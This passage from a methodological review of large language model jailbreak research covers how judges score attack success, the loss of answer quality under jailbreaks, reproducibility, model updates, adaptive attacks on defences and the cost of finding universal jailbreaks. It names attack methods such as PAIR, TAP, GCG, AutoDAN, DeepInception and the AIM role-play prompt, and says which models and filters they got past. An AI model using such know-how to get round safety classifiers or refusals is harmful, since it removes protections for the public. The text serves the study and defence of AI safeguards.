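| Translation | Uses languages with little training data | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Plain request | No attack | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under phrase matching, with 144 successes out of 150, and last under the rubric, with four. The disagreement alone doesn't show which judge was wrong, so Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses that the classifier's selection step had picked for Vicuna. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English. For example, when asked for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer, it returned a sentence describing such a letter. It had probably taken translation to be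 the task. Phrase matching counts these responses as successes because they contain no refusal, even though they give no help.

The judges can't be ranked from lenient to strict. The classifier counted far more successes than the rubric for translation, but none for DeepInception, where the rubric counted 56. The fictional form may have misled the classifier, or the rubric may have credited vivid stories with little usable content. Determining which would require independent human labels. Phrase matching can also miss successes. For the in-context attack on Vicuna, it counted 20 and the rubric counted 22, presumably because a response can contain a listed phrase and still answer the request.

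The rubric's results need some caution. Qwen3-30B judged the replies, but it also wrote the persuasive prompts and guided PAIR's search. With Vicuna, the persuasion method succeeded on all 50 requests, with an average score of 1.0, the maximum. A small model from 2023 may have given 50 answers that were as specific and convincing as possible, but a lenient judge seems at least as likely. The original checks on StrongREJECT don't settle this because they used a different judge model.

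Nguyen and colleagues ran a follow-up on Vicuna, scored by the rubric, in which they changed how many responses each method could draw. In the main test, rewriting had succeeded on 64 per cent of requests and DeepInception on 32 per cent. But rewriting could draw up to 25 responses per request, from five separate searches, while DeepInception drew one. When both were limited to five, DeepInception rose to 66 per cent and rewriting fell to 16 per cent. Rewriting still used extra calls to the model for rephrasing. It also went from five starting points to one, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

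The choice of judge mattered just as much when no attack was used. In the team's earlier-described experiment with 100 attempts at each plain request, at least one attempt succeeded for 100 per cent of requests according to phrase matching, 80 per cent according to the classifier and 50 per cent according to the rubric. Some of the responses that phrase matching counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

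Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no significance tests, did not repeat the full experiment to measure variation, and had no independent labels for the responses. The informal hand check of responses to the plain requests relied on one author's judgment. The methods had different budgets, and the record is incomplete on which of several responses each judge saw. The study grew out of a thesis whose version of the StrongREJECT formula leaves out the rescaling step, and the code still needs checking. These limits could not plausibly explain a gap between 144 and four, which the hand-read translations also support. The order of methods a few points apart, such as GCG and rewriting, is much less certain.

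### How closely judges agree with people

Two papers from 2026 provide the labels that this study lacked. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the team behind Generation Exploitation) collected GPT-4o mini's responses to several kinds of jailbreak and removed the explicit refusals, which are easy to judge. They labelled the remaining 330 responses by hand, counting one as a success only if the model had understood the request and answered it completely. Only 73 responses, or 22 per cent, passed.

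Their own judge, also called JailMeter, tries to remove the padding that jailbreaks produce, such as role-play and disclaimers. One copy of a language model splits the response into small units of meaning, and another extracts those that bear on the original request. Two more rate the extract, one for relevance (s_rel) and one for conciseness (s_con), and their feedback guides the next extraction. The process continues while

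s_rel − β(1 − s_con)

keeps rising, up to a maximum number of rounds. The constant β sets the penalty for irrelevant material. A final judge then sees only the request and the extract. This final judge was 87.9 per cent accurate without any extraction, 90.9 per cent with one round, and 97.3 per cent with the full process.

Huang and colleagues tried eight existing judges on the same data. One, based on the moderation model Llama Guard, never reported a success but was still 77.9 per cent accurate, because that was the share of failures in the data. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide when most responses belong to one class. The judge from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 attacks reported far too many successes. Its published error rates imply that it correctly identified 72 of the 73 successes but also counted 233 of the 257 failures as successes. That would give a success rate of 92 per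 cent, compared with 22 per cent from the human labels. Its TPR and FPR are so close that the correction formula would multiply any sampling error by more than twelve.

Part of this gap comes from different definitions of success. Chu and colleagues' judge counts a relevant response as a success if it provides some of the requested information or just expresses willingness to, whereas the human labels required a complete answer. Many of the 233 verdicts may therefore be correct by the judge's own standard. But Chu and colleagues' success rates probably overstate the share of requests the models fully answered, at least for attacks that produce many partial or evasive responses.

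Mu tested six judges, including JailMeter, on these 330 responses and on JailbreakQR, a set of 400 others. The JailbreakQR responses come from four models and five attacks, and include refusals. Three people labelled each one as failed, partly successful or successful, and Mu counted partial successes as successes. Five of the judges need a general-purpose language model, and Mu gave them all the same one so that differences between them would come from their procedures. The sixth, HarmBench, kept its own classifier.

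JADES (2025), a judge that Chu developed with other colleagues, had the best results on both sets. It divides a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the parts of the response that answer each one. It was 92.3 per cent accurate on JailbreakQR and 95.2 per cent accurate on the JailMeter data, and it wrongly passed 5.8 and 3.9 per cent of failures. StrongREJECT came next, with 89.5 and 93.0 per cent accuracy, followed by HarmBench. JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, was 85.5 per cent accurate on the JailMeter data, but only 64.7 per cent of the responses it passed were real successes.

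A judge's errors can also partly cancel out. The JailbreakBench figures imply that the judge missed 18 real successes and counted 30 failures as successes, so it was wrong about 48 of the 330 responses. It would still have reported a success rate of 26 per cent, close to the true 22. On a different attack, with a different mix of errors, the reported rate could be far off.

Even JADES's error rate is too high for experiments that allow many attempts. If each failed attempt had an independent 5.8 per cent chance of being judged a success, an attack that always failed would still have a 95 per cent chance of at least one false success in 50 attempts. The error rate would presumably be lower if every response were a refusal.

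Some results depend heavily on the model behind the judge. In Huang and colleagues' test, which used GPT-4o mini, StrongREJECT recognised only 25.7 per cent of real successes. They blamed its abstract criteria. Mu applied the same rubric to the same data with an uncensored version of a Qwen model, and StrongREJECT's F1 score rose from 37.5 to 85.0 per cent. F1 combines the share of real successes recognised with the share of reported successes that are real. The criteria had not changed, so they can't fully explain the earlier result. The score needed to count as a success may have differed, or GPT-4o mini may have tended not to give harmful text high scores. JailMeter did worse in Mu's test than in its developers' test, where it was 97.3 per cent accurate. Mu ranks it below JADES on every measure, which puts its accuracy below 95.2 per cent on the same data.

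Both datasets came from teams that were also proposing a judge, and a team may build the same idea of success into its dataset and its judge. JADES did best on the other team's data as well as its own, which makes its lead more convincing. Both datasets are in English and fairly small. The three people who labelled JailbreakQR did not always agree (their agreement was 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be due to disputable labels.

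### Whether the answers are correct

A response can be specific, convincing and wrong. Checking whether a dangerous answer is correct requires an expert, and even an expert can't tell whether the same model would have given a better answer without the jailbreak. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, either by instruction or by fine-tuning, then used jailbreaks to overcome the refusals and marked the answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

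tax = (accuracy before refusal training − accuracy when jailbroken)/(accuracy before refusal training).

The accuracy when jailbroken counts only questions that the model answered, so a jailbreak that often fails is not penalised twice.

The jailbreak tax, the share of a model's original accuracy that is lost under a jailbreak, varied widely among the eight methods tested. Llama 3.1 70B originally answered 93.9 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems correctly. Under PAIR the tax was 91 per cent, so only about 8 per cent of the answers obtained were correct. Many-shot jailbreaking and fine-tuning reduced accuracy only slightly. A simple counter-instruction that cancelled the order to refuse did not reduce it at all, so the refusal training had not damaged the underlying ability. Methods that got past refusals about equally often could differ greatly in the quality of their answers,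 so success rates did not predict the tax.

An instruction to refuse mathematics may be unlike real safety training, so Nikolić and colleagues also reworded mathematics problems to involve topics such as bombs or drug trafficking. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of these without any extra training. As a control, they made a second version about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model could solve in that form. PAIR and TAP got answers over 99 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26 per cent. This is much smaller than the loss on Llama, but still substantial for a method with an almost perfect success rate.

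Souly and colleagues had found the same tendency in 2024 when they tested 37 jailbreaks on two tasks. They gave Dolphin harmful requests, which it answers even without a jailbreak, and gave GPT-4o ordinary exam questions. Neither task involved a refusal to overcome, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak's effect on the model's ability. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals elsewhere tended to reduce quality the most.

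The two papers report different results for PAIR, which was one of the most effective methods by the StrongREJECT score but the most damaging in the mathematics test. One possible reason is that a mathematics problem has a single right answer, which a small change in wording can alter, while a general explanation can still fit a heavily reworded request. Nikolić and colleagues tried to prevent such changes by telling PAIR's attacking model to leave the question itself unchanged. Another possible reason is that the rubric gives high marks to fluent answers whatever their accuracy. Huang and colleagues found a related problem when they retested older attacks. Methods that repeatedly rework a request often drift from its original meaning, so the target model complies with a request the attacker did not intend.

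In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues found the tax about as high on the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as on the smaller ones, but more recent results suggest that it is shrinking. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) compares several of Anthropic's Claude models on five sets of questions. The average loss was 30 to 40 per cent on Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 0 to 25 per cent on Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning setting. On every set, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. On two sets, the proportional loss did not shrink steadily, because the stronger models' ordinary accuracy rose faster than their jailbroken accuracy. The poor quality of jailbroken answers in 2024 is therefore not a reason to assume that a current model's are poor.

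### What a score leaves out

What makes a response harmful depends partly on the type of request. A threatening message does harm once it is sent, and its accuracy hardly matters, but instructions for a dangerous task are harmful only if they are correct and someone can carry them out. A rubric that scores every response on specificity and convincingness ignores this difference. It may give full marks to a detailed plan that could never work and low marks to a fragment containing the one fact the reader was missing.

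Nikolić and colleagues distinguish whether a jailbreak restores a model's ability from whether that ability is useful for causing harm. Their method can test only the first, because its questions are harmless. They suggest that developers give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training, which would allow the same comparison on harmful tasks with checkable results, such as those in cybersecurity.

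These scores also don't measure how much a response adds to what an attacker could have found without the model. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. This made the responses easier to check and meant publishing them would create little danger. But a model can therefore get a perfect StrongREJECT score by telling people things they could easily have looked up.

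## Whether published results can be repeated and how they age

Researchers can check a published success rate by repeating the original test, by comparing the method with rivals on the same test, or by trying it on newer models and defences. A method can pass one of these checks and fail another. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang and colleagues rebuilt TAP and found that it succeeded on 86 per cent of requests against GPT-4o, fairly close to the published 94 per cent, but on none against GPT-5.1.

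### Repeating the original test

Fang and colleagues used language models to rebuild 30 attacks from 26 papers. They had official code for 22 attacks and only the paper's text for the other eight. For each attack, they picked one result from the paper's main table, usually the one for the most recent GPT model, and tried to match the original requests, target model, settings and judge.

On average, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 0.26 percentage points more often than the papers had reported. This average is close to zero partly because high and low results cancelled out. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above it, and differed from it by an average of 5.7 points in either direction. Three of the differences in the results table don't match the rates beside them. Recalculating them raises the 5.7 to 5.9 and leaves the overall average at +0.26. Eighteen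 of the 30 attacks came within five points of the published rate, and six missed it by more than ten.

Chance probably explains some of the smaller differences. If an attack's true success rate is 85 per cent, two tests on separate samples of 100 requests will differ by about four points on average. Two tests on the same 100 requests should differ by less, because only the responses vary. Chance is less likely to explain differences of more than ten points.

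The study's procedure also moved low results closer to the published rates but did nothing similar for high ones. When a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short of the published rate, the team ran an extra round of repairs and kept the repaired version only if it did at least as well as the old one. This reduced the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 points to 7.6. The repairs may well have corrected real mistakes, but the team had no matching procedure for finding mistakes that raise a success rate, even though four other attacks came out more than ten points above their published rates. Fang and colleagues attribute the largest excess, 20 points, partly to more reliable retries, so in that case they had improved the attack as well as reproduced it.

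The effect on the average is easy to estimate. Without the repairs, the average over all 30 attacks would have been lower by

6 × (16.2 − 7.6)/30 ≈ 1.7 points,

which turns +0.26 into about −1.5. (The same six attacks have a smaller final shortfall in the main results table, 5.7 points, which would make it about −1.8.) That is still a small average difference, so the repairs don't overturn the main finding. But for those six attacks the published rate helped decide when the work was finished, and their agreement with it is weaker evidence than the agreement of the other 24.

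Half of the attacks had published rates above 90 per cent, which left little room for a higher result. A high rate can also hide differences between two versions of an attack, since both may succeed nearly every time on an easy target. Fang and colleagues recognised this problem and manually compared four of their versions with the original code, scoring each out of 16 for faithfulness. All four passed, with scores from 12 to 16.

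The choice of papers limits how far the finding extends. Fang and colleagues included only papers that reported results on AdvBench or on the requests from JailbreakBench, both public. Papers that use their own unpublished requests are presumably harder to repeat, but the study provides no evidence about them. It also left out white-box attacks such as GCG. The target was a version of GPT-4 in 29 of the 30 cases, and GPT-4o replaced the human judges where the original papers had used them.

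Attacks had higher success rates relative to their published figures when Fang and colleagues had the original code. The 22 attacks with code averaged 2.0 points above their published rates, while the eight without it averaged 4.5 points below. This comparison is rough because the attacks differ, but the team also rebuilt five attacks both ways. Those five averaged 66.5 per cent from the text alone and 86.3 per cent with the code, against a published average of 77.0. For one attack, using the code raised the success rate by 49 points. The team had chosen some of the five because they had exceeded their published rates by the most, so it is unsurprising that the versions with code beat the published average. The gap between text and code is more informative, because it means that papers leave out details that affect the result. Someone who rebuilds an attack from a paper and gets a low rate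 can't easily tell whether the original claim was exaggerated or the copy is faulty.

The study's 82.5 per cent code-reuse figure doesn't measure whether results repeat either. Fang and colleagues counted their whole library of common code, 2,014 lines long, as part of every attack. For an attack with x lines of its own, the reuse share is therefore

2,014/(2,014 + x).

An attack with 101 lines of its own scores 95 per cent, and one with 1,385 scores 59 per cent. A completely original idea will score high if it takes few lines to write.

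### Putting many methods through one test

Even a repeatable result can be impossible to compare with results from other papers. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, reviewed ten earlier papers on automated attacks and found at least nine different test setups. The papers also rarely compared the same methods, so it was unclear which attack was best.

One difference was the maximum length of the target model's reply. With judges that search for refusal phrases, this choice alone could change a success rate by up to 30 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues set the limit at 512 tokens. They also had the target model always choose its most probable next token, which removes randomness from the result but does not show what an attacker could gain by asking again.

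HarmBench contains 510 harmful requests, 400 in text only and 110 that include an image. Some come with background material, such as details of a particular person, so that a search engine would be of little help in answering them. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 requests for developing attacks and defences and kept the other 410 for the final test, with a rule against tuning methods on them. They ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. No attack worked well against every model and defence, no defence stopped every attack, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

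*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) collected the prompts that attacks had produced, so another team can send exactly the same text to a model without rebuilding the attack. It also includes 100 requests, a stated threat model (what the attacker knows and can do), standard system prompts and message formats, scoring functions and a public leaderboard. Its developers intended the prompt collection to grow as new attacks appeared.

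Even with a common set of requests, a limit of 50 steps can mean very different amounts of work, because developers of attacks count "steps" differently. *JailbreakRadar*, Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 attacks, defined a step as one modification of the prompt and allowed 50 for each request. However, GCG and a related method had 500 steps of their own kind, chosen to make their performance and efficiency comparable with the rest. Fang and colleagues ran their 30 rebuilt attacks through a common test on ten models, but let each attack keep its original budget. Each test used one set of requests and one judge throughout, but neither gave every attack the same number of attempts.

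The two tests indicate how much results vary between models. The figures below are success rates in per cent, averaged over the attacks each team could run on the model.

| Test | Target model | Average | Least successful attack | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | 75 | 49 | 100 |
| Chu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 71 | 14 | 100 |
| Chu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 26 | 0 | 55 |
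| Fang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 79 | 50 | 100 |
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 30 | 0 | 94 |
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | 9 | 0 | 82 |

Chu and colleagues could run only 12 of their attacks on DeepSeek-V3, because the others needed more access than they had. Those 12 have an average success rate of 20 per cent on Llama 3.1, so the difference between the two models is a little larger than the table shows. Some of the rates are probably too high for all the models, because the test set includes disputed requests and the judge is lenient, but these problems are unlikely to explain a 55-point difference.

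An average success rate can make a model look safer than it is, because an attacker needs to find only one method that works. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, completely resisted half of the 30 attacks, yet one attack succeeded on 82 per cent of requests. The average also depends on which attacks the testers included. GPT-3.5 has similar averages in both tests, but its lowest rate is 14 per cent in one and 50 per cent in the other. Much of that difference comes from the older encoding attacks that only Chu and colleagues tried.

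The ranking of attacks also changed from model to model. In Fang and colleagues' test, attacks that revise their prompts in response to the target's replies averaged 71.5 per cent on GPT-4, while those that generate random variants averaged 45.0 per cent. On GPT-5.1, the first group averaged 26.8 per cent and the second 50.9 per cent. Results from a single model are therefore weak evidence that a new method is better in general.

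### What happens when the target changes

An attack's success rate can fall even if the attack hasn't changed. Chu and colleagues tested 12 black-box attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from January to August 2024. On February 16, OpenAI moved GPT-3.5 to a new version, and every attack except PAIR became less successful. Forum prompts and most attacks that disguise a request largely stopped working, while PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzzer stayed fairly stable over the whole period. GPT-4 kept the same version number throughout, and only two attacks declined slightly. Results in this test aged mainly when the developer replaced the model, so the exact model version is more useful than the date for interpreting a success rate.

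A jailbreak prompt may succeed less often after an update because the developer patched that prompt, by training the model or a filter to recognise it, or because the developer removed the weakness it exploited. Trying the same idea in new words helps to tell these apart, because a reworded prompt will often still work if the developer only patched the old one. Reworded versions of old prompts worked on ChatGPT when Shen and colleagues tried them.

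Llama 3 refused every question wrapped in AIM, the old role-play prompt, which is another sign of patching. This kind of patch still stops people who copy a prompt from a website and don't know how to change it, but it gives little protection against someone who can write a new one.

Filters face the same problem, and a developer can update them much more often than the model. *JailbreaksOverTime* tests how quickly a filter goes out of date, using about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's prompts missed a growing share of jailbreaks over the following nine months, rising from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent.

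They then retrained the detector every week, using its own verdicts as labels instead of new human ones. Over the whole period it caught 99.7 per cent of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging one harmless prompt in a thousand. Without retraining, it caught 95.8 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. Retraining on human labels did no better than retraining on the detector's own. Using the detector's own labels worked because each week's jailbreaks were similar enough to the previous week's for it to label them correctly. It worked less well when the detector started with only one week of labelled data.

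The collection makes the detector's task easier than it would be in practice. The developers created about 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts by repeatedly sampling from 76 originals, weighted by their votes on the website JailbreakChat, and adding a different harmful request each time. Once the detector had learned one of the 76, the same text would recur many times. The collection also includes only single-message prompts written by people in 2023.

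The retrained detector did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of attack. The team generated prompts with GCG and with one of the two methods called AutoDAN, neither of which was in the data. Of the prompts that produced harmful replies, the detector caught 14 per cent of those from GCG and 10 per cent of those from AutoDAN. Weekly retraining had kept it up to date with gradual changes in a familiar style, which is much easier than recognising a new one.

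A second system in the same study detects jailbreaks by their effect rather than their wording. When a prompt has drawn a harmful reply, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, attaches ten other harmful requests to it and checks whether a model answers those too. This caught 79 per cent of the successful GCG prompts and 51 per cent of the successful AutoDAN prompts. It did worse than the retrained detector on ordinary prompts, missing about 4 per cent of the successful ones, and it can act only after a model has given a harmful reply. Its developers suggest using it to alert human analysts to new kinds of attack.

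### Testing a defence against attacks that adapt to it

Anyone who builds a defence can choose which attacks to test it on, and published attacks are the obvious choice. Let A be the set of attacks in the test, A\* the set of all attacks that a real attacker could use, and D the defence. Because A is only part of A\*,

max over A of ASR(a, D) ≤ max over A\* of ASR(a, D).

The highest success rate in the test is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. If the attacks in A are older than the defence, an attacker may be able to do far better than this limit, because the defence's developers could study those attacks and an attacker can study the defence.

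Chu and colleagues' results for PromptGuard, Meta's input classifier, show how much a defence's measured effectiveness can depend on the attacks used to test it. Seven of their attacks were forum prompts or methods that start from existing jailbreaks. PromptGuard cut the average success rate of these seven from 60 per cent to practically zero. For four attacks that need no existing jailbreaks, including PAIR and TAP, it cut the average only from 59 per cent to 53 per cent.

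Even the 53 per cent may be too low for a determined attacker. PAIR and TAP date from 2023 and PromptGuard from 2024, so neither attack was designed to get past PromptGuard. In an adaptive evaluation, testers assume that the attacker knows about the defence and adapts the attack to it. *JailbreaksOverTime* explicitly assumes that the attacker either doesn't know about the detector or doesn't try to evade it, and its 99.7 per cent detection rate applies only under that assumption. An attacker who could submit prompts and see which ones the detector blocked might do much better than the people whose prompts are in the data.

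Testers may fail to break a defence only because they lack skill or time, so an adaptive test still gives only a lower limit on how vulnerable the defence is. Adaptive results are also harder to repeat than results from a fixed list of prompts, because two teams will adapt their attacks in different ways. A useful report would include how much the testers knew about the defence, how many attempts they made, and the prompts that succeeded.

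The main argument for keeping test sets fixed is that they catch regressions, where a new version of a model fails on something an earlier version handled correctly. If the test also changes between versions, the tester can't tell whether a different result comes from the model or the test. Fang and colleagues therefore propose, as future work, numbered releases of their collection with regression tests, so that results from different years remain comparable as new attacks are added.

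Old prompts can expose serious failures too. AIM, for example, worked on every question with DeepSeek-V3. Failing on a well-known prompt is strong evidence of poor safeguards, because anyone could find the prompt and use it. Passing is much weaker evidence of good safeguards, especially on a public test set, since the developer may have trained the model on those prompts.

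## How much effort and money a jailbreak takes

A system that resists every published jailbreak may still fail against someone who keeps trying. So testers of deployed systems increasingly measure how many hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, or how much money an attacker would have to spend.

Most of the effort and money goes into finding a jailbreak, because the attacker can then reuse it. An average success rate doesn't measure how much effort or money the search took.

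### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests developers' safeguards by attacking them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system's safeguards with a publicly known attack. Breaking the later system's safeguards took over seven hours and required a new attack. AISI describes this as a roughly 40-fold increase in time.

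Both attacks were universal jailbreaks. AISI had found at least one universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so a pass-or-fail test would have given all the systems the same result. AISI argues that delay is still valuable because it gives society time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available.

The comparison covers only requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. It measures whether the model complied, which doesn't show that a novice could use the answers. The 10 minutes for the earlier system is also only the time needed to apply a known attack, while the time for the later system includes inventing one.

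The UK government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". Two systems are too few to establish an improvement between generations. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk he gave as leader of AISI's red team, Davies describes differences nearly as large between tests from the same period. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, a 30-fold difference. Among the latest models from different providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Comparing a different pair of systems could have shown a much larger improvement, or a decline.

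Luck matters too, because each figure is a single search. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of work. If two systems were equally hard to break, the chance that the later one would take at least 42 times as long as the earlier one is

1/(1 + 42) ≈ 2.3 per cent.

The later system was therefore probably harder to break, but how much harder is very uncertain. Under the same assumption, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the average times runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. Davies himself calls hours a "pretty rough metric".

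In May 2026, Davies's team got hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This result can't be added to the earlier comparison because it concerns a different kind of misuse. It may mean that OpenAI had by then applied to hacking the kind of safeguards that developers once used mainly for biology.

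AISI attributes the differences to how much developers invest in their safeguards. In a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard science test accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), which suggests that models don't become much harder to break just by becoming more capable.

### A price for each universal jailbreak

The hours a jailbreak takes depend on who attempts it, and may differ greatly even between experts. FAR.AI tried to remove this variation by running the same attacks on every model and recording the cost. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) reports the results for four current models.

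The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. A program combined them at random into 1,000 candidates, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500 by hand. The team tested each candidate on eight harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber. If a candidate worked on at least half of an area's requests, the team tested it on 24 new ones, and if it again worked on at least half, on the area's full set of 72. The team called a candidate universal if its success rate passed 75 per cent in at least one area.

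| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random candidates | Universal, of 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Estimated at over $14,000 |

Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the top two models and the bottom two. Expertise also made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert's candidates were universal, compared with 6.3 per cent of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46 and 1.8 per cent. One person wrote all the expert candidates, so another expert might have done better or worse.

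Grok 4.5 was not always safer than the older Grok 4.3. Ten of the expert's candidate jailbreaks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four areas. Overall, random search found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3.

The average cost is the amount the team spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. Multiplying the average by that number gives total testing spending of about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini. These figures exclude the labor of building the toolkit, so an attacker without it would pay more. The number of jailbreaks used in the average also includes near-copies of one jailbreak as separate finds.

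Timm and colleagues therefore calculated a second price, for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak but wants to be sure it is reliable. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops those that fail more than half, and tests the rest on up to 103. That number is large enough to limit the chance of accepting a jailbreak with a true rate of only 75 per cent to about 5 per cent, while accepting one with a rate of 85 per cent about four times in five. The estimated cost is

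c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (N/W) × R.

Here c is the price of one attempt, and s is the average chance that a candidate passes the eight-request screen. N is the number of candidates, and W is the number expected to pass both the screen and the full test, so an attacker must try roughly N/W candidates to find one that passes both. R raises the price when the successful candidates are variations on one idea, because an attacker is less likely to find one idea than any of several.

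By this measure, jailbreaking Grok 4.5 cost between $102 and $206 in the four areas where random search found universal jailbreaks, and jailbreaking Gemini cost between $307 and $581. The models ranked in the same order when the team varied the assumptions, but the ranking of the areas depended on the measure. In its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI calls cyber Grok's weakest area, with an average cost of $24, but cyber is the most expensive of the four areas by the second measure.

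The announcement also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok in every area. The technical results contradict this, because a candidate needed to pass in only one area to count, and none of the random candidates passed in biology.

### What zero in 1,000 rules out

For an attack that never succeeds in n trials, the upper end of the Wilson interval given earlier simplifies to

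z²/(n + z²).

With n = 1,000 and z = 1.96, this is 0.38 per cent. Up to about four in every 1,000 random candidates could therefore be universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and still be consistent with the result. The building blocks allow more than 100 million valid combinations, and 0.38 per cent of 100 million is 380,000. There may be none, but a sample of 1,000 is too small to rule out that many.

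Timm and colleagues estimated a cost from the zero successes by setting W to 3. If a search were expected to produce three successes, the chance of finding none would be about e^(−3), or 5 per cent. With three successes expected, an attacker would have to try about 333 candidates on average, which the team estimates would cost $14,200. They say they are 95 per cent confident that an attacker would have to spend at least that much if a universal jailbreak exists. But $14,200 is an average for random search, so a lucky attacker would spend less. If three candidates in every 1,000 worked, an attacker would have a 26 per cent chance of finding one within the first 100.

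The $14,200 figure is also hard to reconcile with the formula. On Grok and Gemini, screening candidates before the full test cut the estimated cost by a factor of roughly five to eleven. For a model that almost no candidate gets past, the formula implies a factor of about 13, because the attacker makes eight attempts per candidate instead of 103. Yet the team gives $14,200 both with and without screening, and for all four models regardless of price. If that figure is right without screening, it should be about $1,100 with it. FAR.AI's claim that costs vary "over a hundredfold" depends on this bound, but the ranking of the models depends only on the counts.

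Errors by the automated judge probably made the counts too low. Measured against human labels on 600 responses, the judge missed 23.6 per cent of successes and counted 2.3 per cent of failures as successes. At those error rates, a jailbreak that worked on 75 per cent of requests would score about 58 per cent and not count as universal. It would have to work on about 98 per cent of requests to reach the threshold.

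The effect may be smaller in practice, since the strongest jailbreaks may produce answers that are easier to recognise. It is likely to be greatest in biology, where the judge missed a third of the successes, compared with 11 per cent in cyber. Biological safeguards could therefore be somewhat weaker than they appear. The judge's miss rate on Claude and GPT models is unknown, because the 200 labelled responses from earlier versions included no successes.

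### Attackers who adapt

FAR.AI left out all adaptive methods, which change the attack in response to the target, because of their cost. Some candidates included a further message after the model's reply, but its wording was fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore apply only to fixed attacks.

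FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5, at the end of June 2026, and found no universal jailbreak among the 1,500 candidates. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts had already found one that got prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. Experts free to develop their own attack had thus succeeded against a model for which a large set of fixed attacks included no universal jailbreak, although OpenAI may have fixed the weakness before FAR.AI's test.

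Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 closed models in *Proprietary Problems*, comparing single-message attacks with longer conversations in which the attacker adapts. In conversations, the success rate rose from 2.2 to 11.2 per cent on Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.7 to 24.7 per cent on GPT-5.4. It fell on all three of Amazon's Nova models, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest conversation rate of any model, at about 8 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The results show that a ranking based on single messages can change when the attacker is able to respond. However, they are success rates rather than counts of universal jailbreaks, so they don't show how much it costs to break any of the models.

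### Thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak

Developers also cite the hours attackers spend as evidence for their own defences. The best-known case is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trained them on examples that language models generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug-bounty programme in which 183 active participants tested a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one in two months and an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts.

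The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then built a version that raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points but needed 23.7 per cent more computation. The 3,000 hours of testing were spent on the prototype, so they are not evidence about the later version. Anthropic tested that version mainly with automatically generated jailbreaks, of which 4.4 per cent succeeded, compared with 86 per cent when the model had no classifiers.

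In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic estimated that 339 participants spent 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000 in total.

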